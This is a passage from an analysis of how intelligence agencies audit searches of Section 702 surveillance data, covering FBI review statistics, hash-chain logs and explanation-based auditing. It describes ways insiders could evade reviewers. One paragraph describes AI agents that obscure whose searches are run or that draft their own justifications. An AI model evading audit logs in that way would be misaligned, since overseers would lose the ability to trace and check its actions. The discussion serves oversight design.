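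Employees also make the opposite mistake and label foreigners as Americans. This gives those foreigners extra protection, but it adds irrelevant entries to the records that reviewers must read. In December 2024, a government report to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court listed 2,275 U.S. person queries, 56 American terms labelled as foreign and 261 foreign terms labelled as American. FBI staff had created 113 of the 261 on purpose while testing their systems. Even after allowing for the tests, the court concluded that the FBI needed to keep more accurate records.

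Even a correct label does not trigger the stricter checks when the partner is a foreigner, as the girlfriend in case 9 was.

### Searches run by automated tools

Software that acts without a person typing a search term has already caused problems with records. One FBI system used standing alerts that automatically marked messages, for example as empty, and the court noted that these alerts may have involved queries. Some of the marks may have made the FBI keep messages longer than its rules allow. The FBI could not determine how many because it could not tell which marks came from the alerts. It had deactivated the alert for empty messages by late October 2024.

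The court examined an NSA system that can automatically search Section 702 data for phone numbers and accounts that the agency has tasked for collection under a different authority, Executive Order 12333. Nobody confirmed that each search met the query standard. The government argued that suspending this function would significantly degrade the agency's reporting, and later concluded that the searches complied. The court did not think the evidence fully supported that conclusion and asked for more evidence.

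*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, infers from heavily redacted documents that the NSA and the CIA have recently adopted tools resembling a search engine with a language model inside. The inference is plausible, but the details of the tools are classified. A search engine of this type converts every stored message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and returns the messages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

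Searching by meaning undermines the idea of a U.S. person term. An analyst might ask who in Michigan has been helping a man in Beirut, and the engine might return an American's messages even though the analyst never typed that person's name or number. A log that records only the question would not identify that American. To make the search auditable, the system would also have to record whose messages it returned and which ones the analyst opened.

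An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, would make it harder to tell who was responsible for a search. If an analyst tells an agent to map a target's contacts, it may run forty searches, choosing each one based on the previous results. A log of only the instruction would omit the people searched for, and if the searches were logged under the agent's own account, there would be no record of the analyst. The log would have to link every search to the analyst and the instruction. Even then, an analyst could word a broad request so that the agent seemed to reach his ex-wife's number on its own.

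The FBI's rules would probably slow such an agent considerably, because it would need a written justification and an attorney's approval before each search for an American. If the agent also drafted the justification, the text would no longer be good evidence of what the employee knew or believed at the time.

The Texas note argues that "human observability" should determine whether an automated action in Section 702 surveillance is valid. That test may work for privacy law, but an auditor would also need records of steps that no person observed, because those steps can determine whose messages an analyst reads.

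### Missing and disabled logs

Sometimes a log exists but the auditors don't have it. The FBI's internal auditors did not obtain the query logs of a second system holding surveillance data until March 2025, nearly five years after the Attorney General ordered their office created. They completed an audit of that system in April 2025.

A more serious risk is that someone with administrator rights prevents logging. Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the National Labor Relations Board, made an allegation of this kind in April 2025, in a sworn disclosure to Congress and a federal whistleblower office. The board is a US agency that handles disputes between employers, workers and unions, and its files include confidential testimony. Berulis said that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had received accounts with almost unlimited access,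 and that IT staff had been told not to keep the usual records of those accounts. He also reported missing logs, disabled monitoring tools and an unexplained outflow of about 10 gigabytes of data.

The board told NPR, the US public radio network, that it had not given the team access and that its own investigation had found no breach. The claim of unlogged access therefore remains an allegation. Missing logs are poor evidence for either side, because the gap could result from someone switching off the recording or from a badly configured system.

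Intelligence agencies use user activity monitoring, software that records what employees do on their computers. In principle, this independent record could capture an action that the query log misses, but it also creates another store of sensitive material. The FBI told the FISA Court that its monitoring records probably include at least some raw surveillance data, and the court found that the bureau had not been enforcing the training rules for people with access to those records.

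### Tamper-evident logs

An administrator could also let the system record a search and change the entry afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 64-character fingerprints. The four-character fingerprints below are invented.

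In a hash chain, the system calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

| Entry | Content | Calculated from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 May, employee 48213, number A | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14 May, employee 50977, number B | 7c1e and entry 2 | b940 |
| 3 | 15 May, employee 48213, number C | b940 and entry 3 | 2fd8 |

Suppose number B belongs to the ex-wife of employee 50977, and a friendly administrator replaces it with a harmless number. An auditor who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 03aa instead of b940, which exposes the change. The administrator could replace b940 with 03aa, but the third fingerprint depends on the second, so he would have to recalculate that too, getting, say, 91c5.

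If the administrator controls the whole log, he can do this and the new chain will be consistent. The defence is to send the latest fingerprint to someone he doesn't control. If the Justice Department received 2fd8 on the evening of 15 May, a chain that now gives 91c5 for the third entry must have been altered. Deleting the third entry would leave a valid chain of two, but its last fingerprint wouldn't match the department's copy. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the search terms, so even an outside body without security clearance could keep it. The administrator can still rewrite entries added since the last delivery, so hourly copies protect the log better than weekly ones.

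A matching chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the last fingerprint was sent off-site. An entry may still have been false when it was written, for example if the employee made up the justification for a search. The chain also can't prove that employee 48213 was at the keyboard, since a colleague may have used his unlocked computer. If the fingerprints don't match, the auditor needs a separate copy of the log to recover the original text.

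A chain also cannot prove that the log is complete. Ten years of unrecorded filter searches would have left every fingerprint intact, because the system never created entries for them. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with an independent count kept by the database. If the database answered 1,000 requests in a day and the log lists 990 searches, the auditor has ten requests to explain. This works only if the database counts every request for data, including those its designers regarded as mere filtering.

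## How people review queries today and what they find

The FBI's review of its U.S. person queries is the best-documented example of people checking searches of intelligence data. A lawyer approves nearly every query in advance, and FBI auditors and Justice Department lawyers both review it afterwards. In the first year of this arrangement, they found few violations, most of them clerical. The published results contain very little about personal misuse, partly because reviewers rely mainly on what the employee wrote.

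### One query from approval to the court

In the invented log entry shown earlier, employee 48213 searched for a Detroit phone number on 14 May 2025 because it had exchanged six calls with the target of a counterintelligence case. Under the process that the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes, the employee would first have stated those facts on an approval form and sent it to the field office's own legal adviser or, at headquarters, to a national security lawyer. The law also lets supervisors approve such queries, but in 2025 the FBI decided to leave approval to lawyers for the time being. An approval lasts at most 180 days.

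Searches for politicians or journalists also need the Deputy Director's approval. Paul Abbate, who held that post until January 2025, told the Inspector General that he examined each request in detail, considered whether a less intrusive source would do, and turned several down. The FBI keeps no record of the requests it refuses. The Inspector General recommended that it start, and the FBI replied that this would take resources without giving Americans any more privacy. But a record of refusals could help an auditor find searches that need explaining, such as a search for a senator's assistant a month after the same employee was refused a search for the senator.

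After the lawyer approves the query, employee 48213 enters the number, the justification and the lawyer's name, and runs the search. He must file the approval form in the FBI's case management system within a set number of working days.

Two offices receive the logs every week. One is the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which the bureau moved into its Inspection Division in 2025. Its auditors check whether the approver had the authority to approve, whether the search term matches the one on the form, and whether the label is correct. They also check that the employee applied any limiters (restrictions such as a date range or a single case file) that the lawyer had approved, and they judge whether the query met the query standard. They try to finish within a week.

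The other office is the National Security Division, whose lawyers judge the same query for themselves. The 2024 law gave them 180 days to do so, so their deadline for this search would be 10 November, but they normally start on each week's queries the following week. At 9,089 queries a year, they have about 175 to read each week.

If something is missing or unclear, the auditors email the employee and copy an FBI lawyer. Before the division's lawyers write to the employee or the office's legal adviser, they check the auditors' worksheet to avoid asking the same question twice. The auditors can also search FBI databases for supporting records. The Inspector General does not report how often anyone confirms that a stated fact, such as the six calls, is true.

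When the division concludes that a query broke the rules, it consults the FBI's lawyers, notifies the FISA Court in writing and includes the violation in its regular reports to Congress. The FBI separately decides whether the employee was at fault.

### Results for April 2024 to April 2025

The Inspector General published the division's findings for the first year after the 2024 law took effect:

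| Finding | Queries |
|---|---|
| U.S. person queries reviewed | 9,089 |
| Noncompliant for any reason | 127 |
| Failed the query standard | 68 |
| of which: typing error in the search term | 37 |
| of which: missing limiter or overbroad term | 13 |
| of which: too few facts | 18 |
| Met the standard but had no attorney approval | 49 |
| Met the standard but had an inadequate written justification | 3 |
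| Sensitive query without the required approval | 9 |

By this count, 98.6 percent of the queries followed all the rules and 99.3 percent met the query standard. The violation categories add up to 129 rather than 127, presumably because some queries fall into two of them. Unlike the FBI's public totals, the figure of 9,089 includes repeated searches for the same term.

A typing error breaks the query standard because the employee probably has no facts about the person whose number they typed by mistake. The employee meant no harm, but may still have retrieved a stranger's messages. The missing approvals were partly due to the requirement being new, since 23 of the 49 occurred in the first two months after it took effect.

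In most of the 68 queries that failed the standard, the lawyer had approved a proper search but the employee ran a slightly different one. Reviewers can find such mistakes by comparing the form with the log. The same comparison would expose an employee who got approval for a suspect's number and then typed his ex-wife's. He could claim it was a typing error, but that would be hard to believe if the two numbers shared few digits.

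The comparison also revealed a mistake by an approving lawyer. An employee had correctly written on the form that seven searches concerned the media and needed the Deputy Director's approval. The lawyer approved them without reminding the employee to get it. The employee then ran the searches without it and did not mark them as sensitive in the system. The lawyer missed the problem despite having all the necessary information, which is a good argument for having a second reviewer.

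The 18 queries with too few facts, about one query in 500, required more judgment. In most of them, the FBI could not adequately connect the search term to the subject of an investigation, or the subject to a foreign power.

### Earlier and later compliance rates

Among the queries that the division reviewed, the share failing the query standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to below 1 percent in the year after the 2024 law. The FBI's internal auditors found a similar trend in two samples that also included searches of data collected under individual court orders. The first sample covered the year to March 2021, and 82 percent of its 2,159 queries met the standard. The second covered July 2021 to March 2022, and 96 percent of its 558 queries did.

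The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Before 2024 the division reviewed only some field offices, usually 20 to 30 a year, and a single employee could change the result. For example, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff report that 5.29 percent of the FBI queries reviewed in the six months to May 2024 were noncompliant, but that the figure would have been 1.61 percent without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

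Batches also distort the rate. If two phone numbers in a batch of fifty fail the standard, the division counts all fifty queries as noncompliant. One careless batch could therefore raise the rate more than dozens of searches for former partners. The rate doesn't measure how many employees broke the rules or how many bad decisions they made.

Official figures published since the Inspector General's review add little about compliance. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff reported in April 2026 that 98.66 percent of the FBI's U.S. person queries were compliant, but that figure covers the same year and is based on the same Justice Department reviews. For the rest of 2025, the staff give query counts but no overall compliance rate. They also report that the FBI has run no improper searches solely for evidence of a crime since the 2024 law, and that only a few batch queries have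 broken the rules since September 2023.

Searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the board's staff that it had not formally studied why, but thought operational needs and greater familiarity with the rules were likely causes. Directed misuse would be most worrying in these searches, so the lack of a published compliance rate for all of 2025 is a significant gap.

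### What happened to the employees

Since June 2023 the FBI has had a formal procedure for deciding whether an employee who ran a noncompliant query was at fault. Its lawyers investigate, the employee can explain, and a senior official decides whether the employee was negligent. The consequences depend on how many findings of negligence the employee has had within 24 months:

| Finding of negligence | Consequence |
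|---|---|
| First | Loss of access to the surveillance data until the employee has retrained and had individual counselling from an FBI lawyer |
| Second | The same, plus attendance at a Justice Department review and attorney approval of every query for between two weeks and a year |
| Third | Loss of access during a full review of the employee's queries, with possible referral to the Inspection Division |

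Between 12 June 2023 and 18 November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 matters under this procedure and found negligence in six. All six employees temporarily lost access to Section 702 data and had to retrain. FBI witnesses told the Inspector General that no employee had yet received a second finding.

Five of the six had not applied the query standard thoughtfully, for example by running searches that the FBI's own training described as unlikely to meet it. The sixth labelled an American search term as foreign to see the results without writing a justification. That search met the query standard and predated the FBI's requirement to write justifications in advance. Still, mislabelling a search to avoid explaining it is more deliberate than the word "negligence" suggests, and someone hiding a personal search would be likely to use the same method.

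The FBI referred another employee to its Inspection Division on suspicion of intentional or reckless conduct, because the employee may have deliberately avoided seeking approval for a number of searches relating to members of media organisations. The Inspector General does not give the outcome.

Most of the employees in the more than 800 matters had made small mistakes, so the total of six findings does not necessarily mean the reviews were lenient. The FBI introduced a fast track for people with up to three noncompliant queries caused by typing errors, in which its lawyers recommend a finding of no negligence without a long investigation. Even so, some witnesses described colleagues who avoided running queries for fear of discipline.

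### What the results reveal about personal misuse

The most relevant published result comes from the FBI's report to Congress on the same 17 months. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff, the FBI found no employee running queries unrelated to its investigations, and all the noncompliant queries it reviewed were connected to investigations. The FBI's procedures give searching for a romantic interest as an example of conduct that employees must answer for before the Inspection Division. Any such search that reviewers recognised should therefore have led to a referral, but the only referral concerned the media.

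This is some evidence that obvious personal searches are rare at the FBI. An employee now has to put his reasons in writing and name a lawyer who approved them, and he knows two offices will read the entry. That probably deters many people who would otherwise have typed in a girlfriend's name out of curiosity. But a search that the reviewers wrongly judged compliant would not have entered the disciplinary process.

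All 68 queries that failed the query standard did so because of their factual basis or their design. The reviewers found no U.S. person query with an improper purpose, which is the fault a personal search would have.

The reviewers did find queries labelled as foreign that had improper but harmless purposes. One employee ran 43 searches to find spam, such as marketing emails, and a random sample contained another such search. The rules at the time did not allow searches for this purpose, though the FISA Court has since approved an exception. The reviewers could recognise these searches because nobody had any reason to disguise them. A man checking on his ex-wife would have to give a false purpose, so the spam cases are weak evidence of whether the reviewers would catch him.

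Whether he was caught would depend on how he cheated. If he labelled her number as American and had no approval, the auditors would probably notice within a week or so. If he invented a link to a real case, the lawyer and both reviewers would start from that false link, and all three could approve the search without anyone checking the phone records. If he labelled her number as foreign, quite possibly nobody would ever review the search.

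Finding no personal searches is also weaker evidence that there were none if the detection rate is low. Suppose the 9,089 queries included five personal searches and reviewers had a one-in-five chance of recognising each. They would miss all five about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). The actual detection rate is unknown because no public results show how often reviewers recognise personal searches already known to be improper.

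Having two offices review the same queries could help estimate how many violations both miss. Suppose the division found 100 violations and the auditors found 90, of which 75 were the same. The auditors would have caught three quarters of the division's cases. If they also caught that share of all violations, the total would be 120 (90 ÷ 0.75). Together the two offices would have found 115, so both would have missed about five.

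The Inspector General decided that comparing the two offices' results to estimate missed cases was not practical. The offices apply somewhat different rules, and each office's assessments can influence the other's, whereas the calculation assumes that they work independently. Even if the offices never communicated, the estimate would be too low for personal misuse, because both rely heavily on the same written justification and a convincing lie would tend to fool both.

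### Queries that few people review

The division reviews only samples of the queries labelled as foreign, from particular offices or occasionally from the whole FBI. Its lawyers ask more questions in these reviews. They send questionnaires to employees and interview them and their supervisors about specific searches, so the lawyers are more likely to notice a strange explanation.

However, these reviews cover few of the searches. The division told the Inspector General that it planned to review four large field offices every two years and the others every three or four years, although staffing might change that plan. Each review covers 60 to 90 days. Even if the lawyers read every query from that period, a 90-day review every two years would cover about 12 percent of an office's searches, and a 60-day review every four years about 4 percent. The reviews of the whole FBI raise these percentages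 slightly.

This matters most for employees with foreign partners, who can avoid the full review without mislabelling anything.

Reviewers also struggle with these searches because they often ask about them weeks or months later, when the employee may have forgotten the reason. Some witnesses therefore suggested requiring a justification for every Section 702 query. Others expected this to be a heavy burden on staff who run dozens or hundreds of searches. At least one medium-sized field office has required both a justification and a lawyer's approval for all its queries since June 2023, and its staff told the Inspector General that the work was manageable. That may not be true of larger offices, but it suggests the FBI could at least try the idea more widely.

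### Whether the full review has continued

The 2024 law required a review of every U.S. person query until 20 April 2026, or until the Attorney General certified that the FBI had set up an internal process for auditing these queries, if that came sooner. Congress then extended Section 702 twice, first to 30 April and then to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The first extension (U.S. Congress, 2026) moved the programme's expiry date by amending a 2008 law. The deadline for the audits is in the 2024 law, so that amendment alone would not have extended the audit requirement.

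The department may have continued the reviews voluntarily. The Inspector General had recommended that it continue them even if the legal duty ended, because the FBI's audit office lacked the staff and expertise to take over. In its September 2025 reply, the FBI promised to keep working with the National Security Division to review all such queries. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff still described the full review as current practice on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before the duty was due to end.

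There is no public confirmation that it continued after that. The FISA Court's rules require the government to report violations it discovers, but that requirement does not oblige it to check every query for them. If the division went back to sampling, the overall compliance rate might hardly change, but the chance of catching a single improper search by an employee would fall sharply.

The court's March 2026 opinion, which is still secret, might explain what the court expects of the reviewers. According to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden agreed to support the second extension after the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee joined him in committing to seek the opinion's declassification.

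### Reviews at the NSA

The NSA began requiring approval for all its U.S. person queries before the FBI did. The National Security Division reviews each U.S. person query that FBI employees have run, but at the NSA it reviews each U.S. person search term that the agency has approved for use. An approved term may be used in many searches or none.

Checking the approved terms would probably reveal personal misuse if an analyst had openly asked for approval to search for an ex-wife. It would not reveal an analyst who skipped the approval, or one who kept returning to an approved person's messages after the official reason had ended. Finding those cases requires reviewing the log of actual searches.

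The NSA reviews its logs and, unlike the FBI, has published cases of personal misuse that these reviews caught, one of them within four days.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff describe query compliance at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center as consistently high since 2023, but their unclassified report gives no percentages for these agencies. Together they approved or used 7,724 American search terms in 2025, slightly more than the FBI, so about half of the terms are covered only by the least detailed public results.

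The NSA's inspector general went further than the Justice Department's by examining the queries themselves instead of relying on the regular reviewers' judgment. It did this in the declassified review that found breaches of the NSA's query rules in early 2019. An outside reviewer who rechecks the searches can find mistakes by the regular reviewers as well as by the analysts. But a review of a few months can't establish how common personal misuse is, particularly if it happens only about once a year.

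### Inspections in Britain

British oversight of bulk data relies on periodic inspections by a commissioner from outside the agencies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner took over this work in 2017 from the office that Mark Waller had held. The agencies monitor their own staff day to day, and the commissioner checks whether their safeguards work.

This approach can expose weaknesses that a reader of individual log entries would miss. In Waller's MI6 case, for example, an officer kept his access after changing jobs. His reasons for searching were legitimate, so a reviewer who saw only those reasons might have approved every search. The remedy was to fix how MI6 managed access, which would also prevent the same problem when other officers changed jobs.

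An inspector who reads a small sample of the log will probably miss a single personal search. Reviewing the searches that the agency's monitoring software rates most suspicious could improve the odds, but the inspector would then depend on the software to flag the right ones.

The low British totals for 2014 to 2016 are also hard to interpret, because they could reflect either well-behaved staff or weak monitoring. The totals do at least separate acts by individuals from organisational failures.

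## Automatic checks of a query against rules, work assignments and personal ties

Human reviewers judge a query mainly by the reason the employee typed, so a convincing lie can get past several of them. Software can compare the query with records the employee did not write, such as his case assignments or the phone numbers in his personnel file. It can do this for every search, including those labelled as foreign, which people rarely review. These checks follow rules that a person can read, unlike statistical models, which learn from past searches what normal behaviour looks like.

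### Blocks, defaults and prompts

Checking a search against a fixed rule requires only the search term, its label and a few facts about the user, such as whether their training is up to date. If a search breaks the rule, the system blocks it, requires more information or alerts an auditor. The NSA system in case 1 applied such a rule when it blocked a search for the employee's home number because the number was American.

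Simple rules can greatly reduce careless searching. The FBI's U.S. person queries fell from about 853,000 in the year to November 2020 to 119,383 in the year to November 2022. During that period, the FBI changed its systems to exclude Section 702 data unless the user asked for it, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of queries. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General dates the main fall to late 2021, just after these changes. Many employees had apparently been searching data they did not need, and stopped once they had to ask for it. But the opt-in does not stop an employee who deliberately looks for his ex-wife's messages, because he can select the Section 702 data himself.

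A rule can use only what the software can recognise. A phone number has a country code, but the American code, +1, also covers Canada and much of the Caribbean, so the software must check the area code too. An email address usually doesn't indicate a nationality.

Another type of rule sends an alert whenever anyone opens a record on a special list. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes hospitals that monitor the records of famous patients this way and otherwise investigate only after a complaint. In 2008, hospital employees looked at the singer Britney Spears's medical record. Such a list protects people whom strangers are curious about, but most victims of personal misuse interest only the person searching for them.

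### The FBI's Navigator and Query Assistant

The FBI's internal auditors have had Query Navigator, a dashboard built by a private contractor, since shortly after the 2024 law took effect. Users can look through past queries, count them in various ways and produce reports. A second version, CDC Navigator, shows the chief lawyer of each field office the queries run by that office. One of these lawyers told the Inspector General that she expected it to become "invaluable".

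The Navigator helps people notice unusual activity, such as one employee running far more searches than his colleagues. But it displays what is in the query logs, so it has the same gaps.

The contractor also helped the auditors develop the Query Assistant, which gives advice before a search. The employee enters the planned search term, its label, the purpose and the justification. The tool rates the query as low, medium or high risk and shows why it may break the rules, with links to the relevant guidance. It detects likely American terms, such as US phone numbers, passport numbers and internet addresses, and prompts the employee to check the label if it seems wrong. It can also compare the planned query with descriptions of past violations that the government has reported to the FISA Court.

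If an employee labels a Detroit phone number as foreign to avoid writing a justification, the label check could immediately detect the mismatch. It would help much less with a name or an email address. It also works only if the employee uses the tool, which the developers kept separate from the FBI's databases so that it would still work when those databases are replaced. When the Inspector General published its review in October 2025, the FBI had not decided how its staff would use the tool.

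Several FBI employees worried that a compulsory Query Assistant would discourage people from searching at all. One doubted the accuracy of the risk scores and feared that staff would rely on them too much. An employee might abandon a proper search because the tool rated it high risk, even though he only needed to explain it better.

A dishonest employee could exploit the feedback by entering his ex-wife's number with an invented reason, then rewording the reason until the high rating fell. The developers were also considering machine learning to help users write compliant justifications, which would make false ones even easier to polish. One remedy would be to keep every draft and show them all to the auditors. The facts in a liar's drafts might change from one version to the next, while an honest employee's revisions would mostly make the reason clearer.

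The FBI planned to launch the Query Assistant in August 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did. The bureau's public inventory of AI uses is too incomplete to show whether the tool launched. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI has 139 approved uses, more than double the number in that inventory. The Query Assistant also might not count as AI, since ordinary rules could perform the functions the Inspector General describes.

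A less ambitious tool might prevent more violations. Several witnesses suggested building the approval forms into the search system, which could then refuse any search that differed from the approved one. Reviewers already compare the search with the form, but only after the search has run. Software could block searches with typing errors, missing limiters or deliberately switched numbers before the employee saw anyone's messages.

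### The study of near-real-time monitoring

In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board advised the FBI to explore "secure automated review and machine learning" to supplement its manual audits. In the 2024 law, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to study technology that would let the FBI monitor compliance in near real time, but it did not order the FBI to adopt the board's advice. The study had to consider the cost of each option and whether the FBI could introduce it within a year.

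The study is dated May 2025, and the Director sent it to Congress in July. According to the PCLOB staff, it concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce such monitoring within a year. This is little evidence of whether the software would work, and an agency with more money or a newer database might reach a different conclusion.

The FBI's main search system is a large part of the problem. Witnesses called it "antiquated" and "brittle", and some changes to it are impossible. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found similar obstacles across the bureau, including old computer systems, tight budgets and difficulty hiring technical staff. The FBI also told the auditors that commercial products may contain AI functions that it cannot inspect. Its use of AI has grown a lot since then, with 139 approved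 uses, but new tools elsewhere in the bureau don't make the search system easier to modify.

Staffing is another constraint. The FBI's internal audit team had about seven people, and its agreement with the contractor was due to end in 2026. The Inspector General expected the team to lose half its workforce as a result.

Faster monitoring would mainly limit the damage from repeated misuse. The FBI's auditors already try to review each U.S. person query within a week. An alert within minutes could let them suspend an employee's access before he ran a second search. Speed matters less for a single search, because he has already read the messages by then. To recognise a lie, the software needs better information about the employee and the person he searched for, which faster monitoring does not provide.

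### Monitoring at Uber and in police forces

A company can have automatic alerts and still fail to monitor its staff, as Uber did. In November 2014, after press reports that employees were looking up riders' journeys, Uber promised to closely monitor access to personal data. It developed an automated system the following month but stopped using it in about August 2015, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2017 complaint against the company.

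The commission alleged that Uber had not designed or staffed the system to continuously review thousands of employees and contractors. While Uber developed a replacement, it did not follow up alerts promptly until May 2016. For about the first six months, it monitored access only to the accounts of executives and other prominent people at the company. During those months, Uber would have noticed an employee looking up a former girlfriend only if a colleague reported him.

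So the system lapsed at least partly because it needed more staff time than Uber had provided. A company that plans to check every search automatically must also decide who will read the alerts.

Police forces have begun to use similar rules for licence-plate searches. In June 2025, Illinois officials said that Flock Safety, a company that sells plate-reading cameras to American police, was introducing software that looks for words such as "abortion" or "immigration" in an officer's stated reason. State law restricts the use of plate data for those purposes. The software can catch an officer who states a forbidden purpose, but he can avoid it by typing "investigation". It would not catch an officer tracking his former partner, because he would not give that as the reason.

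Asking for a case number is better if somebody checks it. An officer can enter the number of a real burglary case and then search for his ex-wife's car. To catch him, the software has to check whether her car appears in the burglary file.

### Finding a work reason in other records

Fabbri and LeFevre, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan, developed a general method for such checks, which they call explanation-based auditing. They designed it for hospitals, where it is hard to decide in advance who may open which record. Medical students can change departments every week, and locking a doctor out in an emergency could harm a patient. Hospitals therefore give many employees broad access and look for misuse afterwards.

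The idea is that a proper search usually leaves traces elsewhere in the database. If a doctor opens a patient's record, the patient probably has an appointment with that doctor. The software looks for a chain of records that starts with the patient and ends with the employee who opened the file. Fabbri and LeFevre give a small example:

| Type of record | Content |
|---|---|
| Appointments | Alice with Dr Dave on 1 January; Bob with Dr Mike on 2 February |
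| Departments | Dr Dave and Dr Mike both work in paediatrics |
| Access log | Dr Dave opened Alice's record on 1 January and Bob's on 2 February |

For Alice, the chain has one link, because her appointment was with Dr Dave. Bob's appointment was with Dr Mike, so the software needs a second link and finds that the two doctors share a department. It can then produce a sentence explaining each access. If Dr Dave opened the record of Carol, whose only appointment was with a surgeon he does not work with, the software would find no chain from her to him. It would leave that access unexplained, and an auditor could ask him about it.

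The general form of a chain, such as "the patient had an appointment with the user", is called an explanation template. An administrator can write templates by hand, but the software can also discover them. It starts with the patient's entry in the log, adds one link at a time and counts how many accesses fit. In the Michigan study, it dropped any chain that fitted fewer than 1 percent of accesses. It had no need to extend those chains, because adding a link cannot increase the number of accesses that fit.

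A person still has to approve the templates, because a common reason for opening a record isn't necessarily a proper one. If employees often looked up colleagues, the software might suggest "the patient works in the user's department" as an explanation.

Databases often do not record who works with whom. For example, a nurse may assist a doctor every day, but the appointments list only the doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred working groups from which employees open the same patients' records. If *n* employees opened a patient's record, that patient adds 1/*n*² to the strength of the tie between any two of them, so records opened by fewer people count for more. Suppose a nurse and a doctor both opened two records, one opened by three employees in total and the other only by the two of them. The strength of their tie is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. The software then divides employees into groups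 with strong ties inside them and weak ties between them.

The method found groups that looked like the hospital's cancer centre and its psychiatric service, including the medical students working in psychiatry that week. But the groups come from the same log that the audit is checking, so two employees who regularly snooped on the same people would appear to be close colleagues.

### How much the hospital records explained

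Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, containing about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. They reported that it could explain over 94 percent of accesses. That figure depends heavily on what counts as an explanation:

| Accesses tested | Records and links used | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
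| All | Appointments, visits and documents involving the same employee, plus repeat accesses | 90% |
| All, on day seven | The same, plus inferred work groups | Over 94% |
| First accesses only | Appointments, visits and documents involving the same employee | About 11% |
| First accesses, day seven | Direct links, with laboratory, medication and X-ray records added | About 34% |
| First accesses, day seven | Longer chains, typically combining two types of record | 51% |
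| First accesses, day seven | Chains that include work groups | 73% |

Most of the log consisted of repeat accesses, in which an employee opened a record he had already opened. The method treats the earlier access as an explanation for the later one. This is reasonable when a doctor treats a patient over several days, but it would also explain away repeated misuse of the same record. Applied to police plate searches, the rule would have explained all but the first of the 164 searches that the Kansas police chief ran on his former girlfriend's car. A better rule would accept a repeat search only if the first one had a work reason.

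The results for first accesses are therefore a better guide to finding misuse. They improved greatly when the researchers added more types of records, which suggests that many unexplained accesses were proper and the data was incomplete. The staff whose accesses most often remained unexplained included anaesthetists and nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. Intelligence agencies have similar employees, such as translators and technicians who run searches for others.

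If the 94 percent share held for the whole week, up to 270,000 accesses would have had no explanation. Reviewers could combine repeated accesses by the same employee to the same patient, but they would still need a way to decide which to examine first.

The study also didn't show how many real snoopers the method would catch. The researchers had no list of known misuse, so they created fake accesses by pairing employees with patients at random. Only about 0.03 percent of all possible pairs appear in the real log, so a random pair rarely has anything in common. A real snooper is more likely to look up a colleague, neighbour or relative, who may well be a patient in the snooper's own department.

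With the smaller set of records and broad work groups, about 7 percent of the accesses that the software explained were random fakes. This rose to 34 percent when the researchers added laboratory, medication and X-ray records. More data and longer chains help the software explain honest searches, but they also make it more likely to explain dishonest ones.

Later research has not fully solved these problems. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the early hospital work as limited by sparse log data, a focus on single providers and a lack of validated measures. Without a test on confirmed misuse, the published percentages mainly measure how much paperwork a hospital can link to its staff's searches.

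Fabbri and LeFevre wanted hospital patients to see a list of the people who had opened their records, with an explanation for each. A patient might immediately recognise her former husband's name, even if the software had found a plausible work reason for his access. Intelligence agencies can't use this check because they can't show their targets who has been searching for them.

### Work reasons for intelligence searches

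The same method could check the facts in an FBI justification. For employee 48213's invented search for a Detroit number, the software would need three links:

| Link | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Search term to target | The Detroit number exchanged six calls with the target's phone between 2 and 9 May |
| Target to case | The phone belongs to the target of case 117 |
| Case to employee | Employee 48213 works on case 117 |

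This check could catch the man who invents a connection between his ex-wife and a real case, because the call records would contain no calls between her and the target. The software would look for a connection itself, so it would not have to understand his justification.

Sometimes an employee has a proper reason to search before any record shows it. PCLOB has explained that agencies use queries to follow up tips and to decide whether to open an investigation. If an informant mentions a phone number in conversation, the number may not be in any file until the employee enters it. The software could prompt the employee to record the source of the tip first, but a dishonest employee could invent a tip. The auditor would then have to check with the employee who supposedly received it.

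Long chains of phone contacts are another problem, because a few calls can connect nearly everyone. If each phone had been in contact with 100 different numbers, two steps from a target could reach 10,000 numbers and three steps could reach a million. The real totals would be lower because contacts overlap, but a taxi company or a bank could still link the target to much of a city. An audit should therefore use short chains and ignore numbers that very many people call.

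The employee must also not be able to create his own justification for a search. If he adds his ex-wife's number to case 117 on Monday and searches for it on Tuesday, the records will connect the search to the case. Software could reject links that he entered himself, or at least show the reviewer who entered them and when. A superior who opens a case to justify a search would be harder to guard against, because the official records would support the search.

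Such a check would be difficult to build at the FBI because its approval forms are in the case management system, while people search a separate, old database. The audit software would also have to search call records and case files, so it would need wide access to sensitive information.

### Matching searches to an employee's personal ties

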